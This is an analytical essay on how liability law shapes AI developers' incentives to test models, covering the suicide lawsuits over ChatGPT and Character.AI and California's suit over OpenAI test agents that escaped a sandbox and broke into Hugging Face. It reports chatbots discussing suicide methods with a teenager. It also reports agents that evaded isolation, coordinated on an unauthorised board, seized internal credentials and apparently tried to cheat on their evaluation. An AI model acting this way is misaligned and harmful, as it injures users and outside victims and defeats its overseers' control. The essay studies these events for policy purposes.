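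Pierce agreed that the existing law discouraged testing but thought these remedies would do more harm. He imagined a cancer patient who had drunk a small glass of orange juice and a cup of coffee every morning for ten years. Both drinks contain natural substances that cause cancer in animals. Under either proposal, the patient could sue the sellers, whose only realistic defence would be that they had tested their products adequately. But courts would have no clear standard for adequate testing. The cheapest useful test cost less than $10,000, while developing a drug and getting it approved cost an average of $231 million. Pierce expected courts to find many reasonable testing programmes inadequate, which would raise the price of useful products or force them off the market.

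Courts did not adopt the proposals. *Getting to Causation in Toxic Tort Cases* reports that by 2009 courts broadly agreed to keep requiring proof that a substance can cause the illness and that it caused the claimant's. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, Wagner (2022) still called for liability rules that would make companies investigate what they had deliberately avoided learning.

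Outside research does not fully solve the problem, because companies can attack it. Wagner (2004) argued that when the stakes are high, companies avoid producing incriminating information and spend money to discredit public research. Suzuki's lawsuit against Consumers Union shows that publishing a test can be expensive for the tester, whether or not the criticism is fair.

### The same incentive for AI developers

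Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers face a similar incentive not to test. Records of careful testing can support a developer's defence, but they can also help claimants prove causation and win punitive damages. The risk of bad publicity would discourage some testing even if nobody could sue, and liability discourages it further.

Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI for two reasons. Manufacturers of cars, chemicals and consumer goods also answer to regulators who can demand tests or information, whereas AI developers face much weaker oversight. The leading AI companies also have so much of the relevant expertise that society relies on them to investigate dangers scientists still understand poorly, such as models evading human control. Rane describes the same conflict, in which the people best able to foresee harmful AI behaviour currently have the least incentive to look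 for it.

The comparison with chemicals has limits because Wagner's argument concerns harms that appear long after exposure, when causation is hardest to prove. In the cold-storage example, the damage was immediate, and computer logs might prove that the agent was responsible even if nobody had tested it before release.

Other AI harms are harder to trace. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a cyberattack using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The victims may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. If the developer had offered the model only through its own servers, it could identify the attacker's requests from its logs. The need to prove causation can therefore reward developers for choosing the riskier kind of release. Negligence law partly offsets this, because a court may find that choosing the riskier release without good reason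 was itself careless.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its new model has a hazard that would cause $100 million of harm. A test would cost $1 million, and a full repair would cost $30 million. If the developer does not test, claimants win only 20% of the time because they lack evidence, so its expected liability is 10% × 20% × $100 million, or $2 million.

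If the developer tests the model, finds the hazard and leaves it in place, claimants can use the results against it. They win 70% of the time and collect $300 million, including punitive damages. The developer would expect to pay $210 million, so it would rather spend $30 million on the repair. Before testing, its expected cost is $1 million for the test plus a 10% chance of a $30 million repair, or $4 million in total.

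| Developer's choice | Expected cost to the developer | Expected cost to society |
|---|---|---|
| Do not test | $2 million | $10 million |
| Test and repair any hazard | $4 million | $4 million |
| Test and leave any hazard in place | $22 million | $11 million |

The cost to society includes harm, testing and repairs, but not damages, which only move money from one party to another. Testing and repairing would save society $6 million but cost the developer $2 million more than not testing, so the developer does not test.

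Courts could change this by making it easier for claimants to win against a developer that failed to test. If claimants won 40% of the time, the untested model would cost the developer $4 million in expected liability, the same as testing and repairing it, and at any higher rate the developer would test.

Abolishing punitive damages would not solve the problem. A developer that found the hazard and ignored it would still expect to pay $70 million, so it would still choose the $30 million repair, and testing would be no cheaper than before. Keeping the test results out of court could make things worse. If claimants still won only 20% of the time after a test, and collected only compensation, the developer would expect to pay $20 million for a hazard it knew about and would have no financial reason to spend $30 million on the repair.

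These figures are illustrative, and the calculation simplifies a lot. It assumes that:

- the test never misses a hazard or raises a false alarm;
- the repair removes the hazard completely;
- a developer that makes the repair pays no damages;
- claimants always obtain the test results;
- the developer can afford any award and cares only about its average cost.

The calculation also leaves out legal fees, lost sales and damage to the developer's reputation.

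If the repair cost less than $10 million, the developer would test voluntarily, because the expected cost of testing and repairing would be less than $2 million. Closing a misconfigured network proxy should cost far less than $10 million, but retraining a model or cancelling its release could cost far more. A developer therefore has the most reason to avoid tests that might force it to retrain or cancel.

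Free external evaluation would not necessarily help. The developer would still expect to spend $3 million on repairs if it accepted the offer, and $2 million on liability if it declined. It could refuse access or limit what the evaluator may examine.

Outside evaluators may also be reluctant to press developers on this. Ramakrishnan observes that evaluators depend on developers' voluntary cooperation for access, and that many of their staff used to work at the leading AI companies. Some probably still have friends there or own shares. These ties could also make it harder for claimants to find qualified experts willing to testify against a developer.

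### Would strict liability be better?

Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, found that strict liability gives companies the right incentive to learn about risks. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes will compare the cost of a test with the harm the test could prevent, which is the same comparison that determines whether the test is worthwhile for society. In the worked example, a developer certain to pay would expect to lose $10 million without a test, so it would prefer to spend $4 million on testing and repairs.

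Wagner objected that Shavell had wrongly assumed that claimants could get the evidence they needed from outside the company. If they cannot prove causation without the company's research, strict liability may barely increase their 20% chance of winning.

Disclosure rules can create a similar problem. In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell showed that forcing companies to reveal what they know about their products can lead them to learn less, because a company that can keep quiet about bad results has less to lose by testing. In their model, this happens under negligence but not under strict liability. Discovery may discourage testing in much the same way, since it lets claimants obtain results that a company would rather keep private.

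Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability partly because advanced AI is unpredictable. As Ramakrishnan describes the argument, a court applying negligence law has to identify an additional precaution the developer should have taken. It would have none to identify if a model behaved dangerously in a way that nobody yet knew how to predict or prevent. Under strict liability the developer would have to pay anyway, so it would have a reason to consider that danger before deciding whether to build or release the model.

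After OpenAI's models broke into several outside services in July 2026, *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) compared advanced AI to blasting with dynamite, which remains dangerous however careful people are. American courts already impose strict liability for such activities. If they did the same for AI, judges and juries would not have to study cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care required. Porcaro acknowledges that courts have traditionally applied strict liability to risks of physical harm, rather than to stolen data or financial loss.

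Porcaro's version would cover harm caused during testing and could make both the model's user and the company hosting the model liable for the full loss. An outside evaluator might then have to pay for the harm if a model escaped during testing. Small nonprofit evaluators could be unable to insure against that risk, which would leave more testing to developers.

Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil about the limits of negligence, arguing that a court can treat the release itself as careless if the remaining danger was unreasonably high. Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability would reduce the incentive not to test in one respect and strengthen it in another.

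Strict liability would help because claimants could get compensation without showing what the developer knew or how carefully it behaved, so internal warnings would do less damage to the developer's case. Those warnings would still matter because evidence of wrongdoing can support punitive damages and lead juries to award more for pain and suffering.

On the other hand, strict liability would make evidence that a model can cause harm more damaging to its developer. Once claimants proved causation, the developer could no longer avoid liability by showing reasonable care. Suppose that the $30 million repair in the worked example left $20 million of the $100 million harm. Under negligence, a developer that tested and made this repair might still owe nothing, so its total expected cost would be $4 million. Under strict liability, if its test results gave claimants a 70% chance of winning, it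 would expect to pay another $1.4 million. It would then test only if claimants could win more than 54% of cases against an untested model, compared with 40% under negligence. Strict liability would make those cases easier to win, but perhaps not by enough to offset the higher threshold.

Ramakrishnan also worries about disasters too large for any developer to pay for. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. One has a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, while the other is more profitable but has a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it has no legal incentive to choose the safer release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had taken reasonable care. A company's lawyers could use the same argument to persuade executives to pay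 for better testing. Weil would address the bankruptcy problem by allowing punitive damages after smaller accidents that reveal a risk of catastrophe, even without proof of malice.

Instead of strict liability, Ramakrishnan would let juries infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. Claimants could then win more often against developers that had not tested, while careful developers could still defend themselves. This would help claimants less when the main difficulty is proving that the model caused the harm.

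In 2024, Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. He now thinks that no liability rule can remove the incentive to avoid bad news, and that the law should require developers to investigate risks and let independent experts check their work.

### Whether good records protect careful developers

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, are more optimistic about developers' incentives. They argue that thorough records of testing and safety decisions reduce a responsible developer's legal risk. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat's owner careless for not fitting a working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved.

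Voluntary safety standards could therefore help courts decide what reasonable care means for AI. Kierans and colleagues point to the risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which asks developers to document how they handle risks. It also suggests planning how to stop developing or deploying a system that proves unacceptably dangerous. A developer that had followed the framework could show a jury its records. Otherwise, it would have to explain why it had not followed the framework.

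Kierans and colleagues' best evidence comes from nuclear power. They cite Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut, whose research with judges, lawyers and insurers found that good governance records can significantly reduce an operator's liability and make insurance and financing easier to obtain. Kierans and colleagues also argue that strict documentation rules for aircraft software have helped innovation by making liability more predictable.

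Unlike AI developers, nuclear operators and aircraft software makers must meet demanding safety rules, so they cannot choose to remain ignorant of their risks. US law also caps liability for nuclear accidents. The evidence from these industries suggests that a company required to investigate its risks benefits from doing so carefully and keeping good records. It is much weaker evidence on whether a company that could avoid investigating would be better off if it investigated.

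Good records could still make testing worthwhile for some AI developers by lowering their insurance or financing costs. In the original worked example, testing costs the developer $2 million more than not testing, so savings above that amount would change its decision. Developers that expect a clean result or a cheap repair have the most to gain from inviting outside evaluators, while those that suspect an expensive problem have more reason to keep them out.

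## Suits over deaths and other harms linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI

Families suing OpenAI over suicides use the results of the company's own ChatGPT tests against it and allege that the testing was rushed. The chemical makers Wagner describes, by contrast, could often avoid liability because nobody had tested their products. Outside researchers have also tested ChatGPT for some of the same dangers, but so far no outside evaluator's finding has been decisive in any of the main cases, which are *Raine v. OpenAI*, Florida's suit against OpenAI, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

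Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents found the conversations on his devices, and on 26 August they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother, discussed suicide methods with him and offered to help him write a note. His parents claim negligence and strict liability, for both the design and the lack of warnings. No jury has yet weighed these accusations, and PolitiFact reports that OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied responsibility.

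### What OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o found

Adam used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. The Raines' most precise evidence about it comes from the system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model) for GPT-5, a later model. The Raines infer from the card that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o with single harmful prompts. GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions, but its score fell to 73.5% when OpenAI tested it with conversations of several turns. The Raines argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o for long conversations but checked its safety almost entirely with isolated questions.

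OpenAI published these figures on 7 August 2025, nearly four months after Adam died. They are better evidence that the design was dangerous, and that OpenAI had constructive knowledge of the danger, than of actual knowledge. By themselves, they cannot show that OpenAI knew about the lower score while he was using ChatGPT. OpenAI was evidently able to run the more realistic test, so a jury could ask why it had not done so before release.

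OpenAI could reply that nobody had established good methods for testing long conversations by May 2024, or that the later test used unusually hard examples, so its results are weak evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI could also point out that it updated GPT-4o after release, so the version that scored 73.5% may differ from the one Adam used.

Outside evaluators also tested GPT-4o. METR studied how well it could carry out long tasks by itself, and Apollo Research looked for the abilities a model would need to scheme against its developer. Neither tested how it responds to a suicidal teenager, so their findings would give the Raines little support. In a more relevant study, RAND Corporation researchers examined how ChatGPT and two rival chatbots answered questions about suicide. Fortune (2025) reports that they found a need for "further refinement" in all three. Because a medical journal published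 the study on the day the Raines sued, it might show notice in a case about a later death, but not in theirs.

### The shortened safety review

The Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning that Google would present a new model on 14 May. They say that OpenAI then cut its planned safety evaluation from months to one week, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time for red teaming. They quote an unnamed employee as saying, "We basically failed at the process." Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leaders of OpenAI's safety work, resigned within days of the launch.

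This account comes largely from news reports. The complaint attributes the one-week figure to "reports," and Adam's father cited "public reporting" for it in his US Senate testimony (Raine, 2025). Newspaper articles would be hearsay if the family offered them to prove how long the testing lasted. The family will need testimony from people who took part, or OpenAI's schedules and messages.

Even if the account is accurate, it may concern a different hazard from the one in the Raines' suit. Some of the complaints about haste came from OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks. Another month of that work might not have included any conversations with a simulated teenager in distress. The Raines therefore face the causation problem that Weil described. They must prove that more testing would have revealed the danger and changed what the company did. The 73.5% score helps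 with the first point, because it suggests what a more realistic test would have found.

The allegation about Altman matters most for punitive damages, because California requires misconduct by someone senior, and a chief executive clearly qualifies. In the Pinto case, Harley Copp testified that Ford's top managers knew about failed crash tests. The Raines instead allege that Altman cut short the search for problems. They also refer to warnings from the safety team, but do not describe one about suicidal users. If discovery produces such a warning, their case for punitive damages will be much stronger.

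### Warnings from Adam's own conversations

The Raines also say that OpenAI had information about Adam in particular, beyond the general hazard that pre-release tests can reveal. According to their complaint, the company's moderation software, which scans messages for harmful content, flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with a confidence score above 90%. The number of flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that he was 16.

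OpenAI's software never ended any of the conversations. The Raines contrast this with requests for copyrighted text, which ChatGPT automatically refuses. They use the comparison to show that OpenAI already had a feasible alternative, as Grimshaw's lawyers did with Ford's safer prototypes.

It is less certain that the flags prove actual knowledge, because perhaps no employee read them. The Raines could argue that a company that builds a warning system should have a person, or at least other software, respond to its warnings, but that argument concerns constructive knowledge and reasonable care. The software also gave Adam's last photograph a self-harm score of 0%, which suggests that the safeguard was defective but makes it harder to claim that OpenAI knew what was about to happen.

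### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded to the complaint on 25 November 2025. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times. The Decoder adds that OpenAI's lawyers accused Adam of repeatedly disguising his intentions to get around the warnings. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users.

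The referrals could help either side. A jury might see a safeguard that worked more than 100 times and a user who was determined to avoid it. It might also conclude that ChatGPT responded to signs of danger more than 100 times and continued the conversation each time. The Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis services, but they object to what it said next.

OpenAI also complained that the family had quoted selectively. It gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can read only the extracts that the parties chose to publish. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, the company said that such cases involve private information that requires sensitivity.

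### When a developer relies on its test results

A developer accused of careless testing will want to show the jury its good results. For GPT-4o, the 100% score is an obvious choice. OpenAI could offer it as proof that the model was reasonably safe, or merely to show that the company sincerely believed it was. The second use, like Suzuki's reliance on favourable government reports, would be a partial defence against punitive damages.

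Once a developer relies on a score, however, the other side can ask how the developer obtained it. The Raines could demand the test questions, the model's raw answers, the grading rules, and any results OpenAI left out of its published documents. They could also ask who decided to use single prompts and whether anyone had suggested longer conversations. Because the Raines claim the testing was inadequate, they would be entitled to much of this anyway. But if OpenAI relied on the scores in its defence, it would find it harder to argue that the records were irrelevant or the demand disproportionate.

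Attorney-client privilege might protect a safety review that a developer's lawyers commissioned, but the developer may have to hand over the review if it quotes the conclusion in its defence. Courts generally do not let a party use the favourable part of a privileged document to prove its case while withholding the rest. A developer that cites an outside evaluation takes a similar risk, because the claimant can subpoena the evaluators.

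In the case against OpenAI, the most important document would be the record of the first test of GPT-4o in long conversations. If the company ran such a test before April 2025 and got a poor result, the Raines would have strong evidence of actual knowledge. If it ran none until after Adam's death, the Raines would have a simpler argument that OpenAI failed to test the product as people used it. Having run no test would be better for OpenAI on punitive damages, which is the advantage of ignorance that Wagner complained about.

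OpenAI might also have to present evidence from its own testing. Under one of California's two standards for defective design, the claimant only has to show that the design caused the injury. The manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its dangers. OpenAI would find that difficult for GPT-4o without evidence of how often the model gave harmful answers.

### The California cases since OpenAI's answer

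Other families and users have brought similar suits. A San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists *Raine* among the cases. Tech Justice Law, which represents the Raines and other plaintiffs, says in its *Case Update* that the suits came from several counties and raise common questions about GPT-4o.

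Coordinating the suits should make test records more useful to the plaintiffs. One judge can settle a dispute about OpenAI's documents for all of them, so a family with few resources can benefit from evidence that another family's lawyers obtained. Each plaintiff must still prove what caused their own loss.

The cases also differ in how much they depend on OpenAI's knowledge. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) summarises the plaintiffs' description of eight of them. Five concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Four include a claim of negligence per se, under which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. A plaintiff who wins on that basis has less need to show what the tests revealed.

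In October 2026, Tech Justice Law announced three more suits that it expected to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. The litigation was ongoing when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* on 1 December.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

The Raines' strict liability claims will fail if ChatGPT is not a product. The best-known ruling on this question is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in federal court in Florida in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge also rejected the company's argument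 that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbot's output.

Conway treated Character.AI as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, but not for her claims about the ideas or expressions that users encountered in it.

The distinction between a defect in an app and the app's expression affects which test findings will be useful. An evaluator who finds that an app does not check users' ages, or never ends a dangerous conversation, has identified a defect. A finding that the model gives bad advice is harder to classify, since the defendant will say that the advice is expression. The Raines criticise ChatGPT's design, including its memory, its tendency to prolong conversations and its failure to stop them, as well as what it said to Adam.

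Conway ruled at an early stage, when a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not have to weigh any test evidence. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families. So no jury will decide whether Character.AI was defective, and no appeals court will review the ruling in her case. State judges in California and Florida may find Conway's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

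### Florida's evidence of what OpenAI knew

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (2026) covers suicides, violence, addiction, children's privacy and harm to users' thinking skills. Unlike the Raines, the state relies heavily on outside research. The table below gives the source of each of its main allegations about what OpenAI knew or should have learned.

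| Danger or failing alleged | Kind of source | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT models may give advice on committing crimes | Company tests | OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 |
| GPT-4o was too flattering | Company statement | OpenAI's post of April 2025 |
| AI could help people make pathogens or attack computers | Company statement | Altman's public remarks |
| GPT-4o had one week of safety evaluation | Current and former staff | Press interviews |
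| OpenAI put products and revenue ahead of safety | Former staff | Leike's email to the board |
| Altman misled the board about safety procedures | Former staff and board members | Sutskever's memos and later testimony |
| ChatGPT gives teenagers plans for self-injury and drug use | Outside study | Researchers posing as teenagers |
| Heavy users are lonelier and more dependent on chatbots | Outside study | A four-week experiment |
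| People using chatbots misdiagnose themselves as often as people without them | Outside study | A trial with members of the public |
| Long conversations preceded suicides, killings and delusions | User reports | Other lawsuits and press articles |
| Children under 13 use ChatGPT | Outside study and press | A survey of young people and news reports |

The 2023 technical report is the clearest evidence of actual knowledge, because OpenAI wrote and published it before any of the deaths. But it is very general. A warning that a model may advise on crimes gives a developer some reason to expect the model to help with a shooting, and little reason to expect it to encourage a lonely teenager to hide his distress.

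The evidence from former staff mostly concerns OpenAI's priorities. It could help persuade a jury that the company was careless, but saying that safety came third does not identify a hazard. Florida's account of the one-week review closely follows the Raines' and relies on some of the same employees' statements to the press, so the two complaints are not independent sources for it.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published the outside study closest to red teaming in August 2025. Its researchers posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT typically gave a brief warning and then a detailed, personalised plan for harmful behaviour. In one test, ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for an imaginary 13-year-old girl. Florida does not allege that the researchers privately warned OpenAI before publication, so it would have to rely on publication and press coverage to show that OpenAI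 had notice.

The four-week experiment, led by the MIT Media Lab, may be better evidence of notice than Florida's complaint suggests. OpenAI researchers co-authored the paper, which appeared in March 2025, so OpenAI could hardly deny knowing the result. It could point out that lonely people may use chatbots more, and that greater loneliness is very different from suicide.

Nearly all the outside research on teenagers that Florida cites dates from 2025 or 2026, so it provides little evidence of what OpenAI knew when it released GPT-4o in May 2024. This matters less to Florida than to the Raines, because the state wants the court to stop practices it says are continuing. A study from August 2025 can show that by 2026 OpenAI had notice of a danger.

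OpenAI can dispute whether the user reports resemble the harm in question, a difficulty that other drivers' crashes also raised in the Tesla trial. Florida took its account of Adam's death from the Raines' complaint, which is not evidence that the events happened as described. But the complaint does show that OpenAI had heard about the alleged events by August 2025.

### Which of Florida's claims depend on knowledge

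Florida makes ten claims, and knowledge plays a different part in each.

| Claim | What Florida needs to show about knowledge |
|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices (three claims) | None for the violation itself. For civil penalties, that OpenAI knew or should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive |
| Collecting children's data | Actual knowledge that it collects data from children under 13, unless the service is aimed at children |
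| Negligence | That the harm was foreseeable |
| Gross negligence | Conscious disregard of a serious danger. Florida alleges that OpenAI was aware of the danger or should have been |
| Strict liability for design | None |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | That OpenAI knew or should have known of the risk |
| Fraudulent misrepresentation | Ordinarily, that OpenAI knew its safety claims were false. Florida alleges that it knew or should have known |
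| Public nuisance | Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that ChatGPT would cause public harm |

Outside findings could support most of these claims, since published research helps to show what a careful company should have known. Civil penalties alone could be large, at up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and Florida's statute counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known better. The claim about children's data most clearly requires actual knowledge. The state must prove that OpenAI knew it was collecting data from young children, and even a perfect test of the model's answers would not establish that.

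Florida also blames ChatGPT for helping the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a separate federal suit over the shooting. OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

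An outside evaluation would address only part of that argument. If evaluators had told OpenAI that ChatGPT helps people plan shootings, their report would suggest that such misuse was foreseeable and that OpenAI should have changed the model, but it would not show that OpenAI knew about this gunman. A claim that the company should have alerted the police would need evidence from his conversations, such as moderation flags or a message an employee had read.

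## California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion

The ChatGPT suits involved people using a product that OpenAI had released, but in July 2026, models that the company was still testing harmed another business. They broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where people share AI models and datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, arguing that the company could have foreseen the attack.

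OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. City & State PA (2026) names one as GPT-5.6 Sol and describes another as "an even more capable" unreleased model. They ran as agents in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that they escaped, then used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers. According to a letter from a group of states, which the Pennsylvania Attorney General (2026) published, after escaping, the agents took over an exposed system at a computing provider and attacked from there. The letter cites Hugging Face's interim count of more than 17,000 hostile actions.

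The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face contacted it. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets but, according to Hugging Face, affected no other models, datasets or applications that its customers use.

### What California claims

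The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC as defendants. It brings claims under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The Attorney General says that OpenAI broke this law by testing dangerous models without proper safeguards and by misleading the public about how safely it tested them. The complaint also alleges public nuisance, which means interfering with a right shared by a whole community or a large number of people.

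California wants court orders that would make OpenAI stop the practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to pay back money it obtained improperly, give up profits from the practices, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties for both defendants would total only $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people a company deceived, which could make the total far larger. Even so, the orders probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties, because they could change how it tests every future model.

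The state is not asking for punitive damages, so it does not have to prove that a senior manager knowingly disregarded people's safety. A company can break the Unfair Competition Law without knowing it, and a misleading safety claim can count as fraudulent even if the company believed it. Knowledge still affects the size of penalties, because judges consider whether a violation was wilful. Knowledge may matter more for the nuisance claim. In California's lead paint litigation, an appeals court based the manufacturers' liability on the fact that they promoted the paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous.

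Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing advanced models without adequate safeguards. OpenAI obviously knew which safeguards it had put on its own models, but it is harder to establish whether it knew that the test environment would fail to contain them. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment. In that sentence, the state doesn't say whether OpenAI knew of the flaws, and it has to prove that knowledge with other evidence.

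### Evidence that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous

California should be able to prove fairly easily that the models were dangerous. The state alleges that OpenAI had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). General warnings are often weak evidence, as with the 2023 report on GPT-4 that Florida cites in its suit. They are stronger here because OpenAI was testing hacking ability, and a company running such a test can foresee that a model might hack something it shouldn't.

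California also alleges that OpenAI knew its models behave unpredictably and often take "destructive, deceptive, and adversarial actions" to complete a task. According to the state, the company puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately leaves them out, or removes them, during training and experiments.

OpenAI could defend removing the safeguards by arguing that a test of the worst a model can do may be useless if the model refuses to try. Evaluators inside and outside the companies often need versions with fewer safeguards for this reason. A judge or jury might accept that argument and still find that removing the safeguards made strong isolation and close monitoring more important. The state argues that OpenAI had neither, although it had assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight.

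### Evidence that OpenAI knew its agents could escape

California says OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists several cases from the complaint. Earlier incidents involved the software package repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also took data from Australian government websites. In one case, agents gained administrator access to important OpenAI systems, including the one that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state says some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

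Eighty escapes would be powerful evidence of foreseeability if OpenAI had known about all of them before the attack. But some may have happened after July, and OpenAI may have discovered some earlier ones only when it searched its records after hearing from Hugging Face. An escape in May that nobody noticed until August cannot prove that OpenAI had actual knowledge in July, though it could help prove constructive knowledge if reasonable monitoring would have revealed it at the time. California therefore needs to establish when each incident happened and when somebody at OpenAI found out.

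OpenAI can also dispute how similar the incidents were, as Tesla did when jurors heard about other Autopilot crashes. An agent that edits a wiki without permission does much less harm than hundreds that break into a company's servers. But if the agents in both incidents got onto the internet through a barrier that should have stopped them, the first incident was a warning about the barrier. The agents' access to OpenAI's own passwords and keys could be even better evidence if it came before the attack, since it would suggest that they could also defeat the company's internal controls.

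The state's most specific allegation about timing is that, in the weeks just before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped the test environment and were misusing other people's computing resources. The two verbs describe different degrees of fault. If an engineer saw an alert and carried on with the test, OpenAI had actual knowledge of an escape, but if nobody looked at the alert, the state has a case about poor monitoring and constructive knowledge. California has left both possibilities open, which is sensible for a plaintiff that has not yet seen the internal records. The complaint makes its allegations "based on information and belief," a standard phrase for facts that a plaintiff has reason to believe but cannot yet prove from its own knowledge.

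Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a public-interest law nonprofit has gone further in a separate suit in California state court, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control without proper safeguards. That would be actual knowledge of the danger, which OpenAI would find much harder to explain than a missed alert.

News reports of California's complaint mention no warning from METR or any other outside evaluator before July. Nothing made public in the case resembles the April email in the cold-storage example. The closest equivalent might be a complaint from an organisation whose systems the agents had already entered. If RubyGems or Wikimedia told OpenAI about an intrusion before the attack on Hugging Face, that would be notice from an outsider, though from a victim rather than a tester.

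### METR's investigation came after the attack

METR published its findings about the attack in August 2026, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports the same two figures from California's complaint. The state may therefore have drawn on METR's work, directly or through an account by OpenAI that used the same numbers.

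METR's findings can help to prove what happened, but not what OpenAI knew in July, because the findings did not exist then. If agents that should have been working separately could organise on a shared message board, the isolation had failed in at least two ways, since they could reach one another as well as the internet. That supports the claim that the environment was badly designed. If the messages were on a system that OpenAI controlled, the state could also ask why nobody was reading them.

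METR and the states disagree about why the agents broke in. In their joint letter, the states say the agents were trying to steal an answer key to cheat on the test, and Hugging Face also thought they were after the answers. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test. This disagreement probably matters less in court than it does to researchers. OpenAI might argue that nobody could have predicted such an odd motive, but the company only had to foresee that agents with hacking skills might attack someone else's computers, whatever the reason.

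To overcome a hearsay objection to METR's findings, the state could call the investigators to testify, and OpenAI could question them about how much they saw and how they interpreted the agents' reasoning. For many basic facts, California can use OpenAI's own admissions instead. In a report of 26 August, the company acknowledged that its experimental models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet and had compromised parts of its research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. METR's work would be most useful where OpenAI's report omits facts or presents them more favorably to the company.

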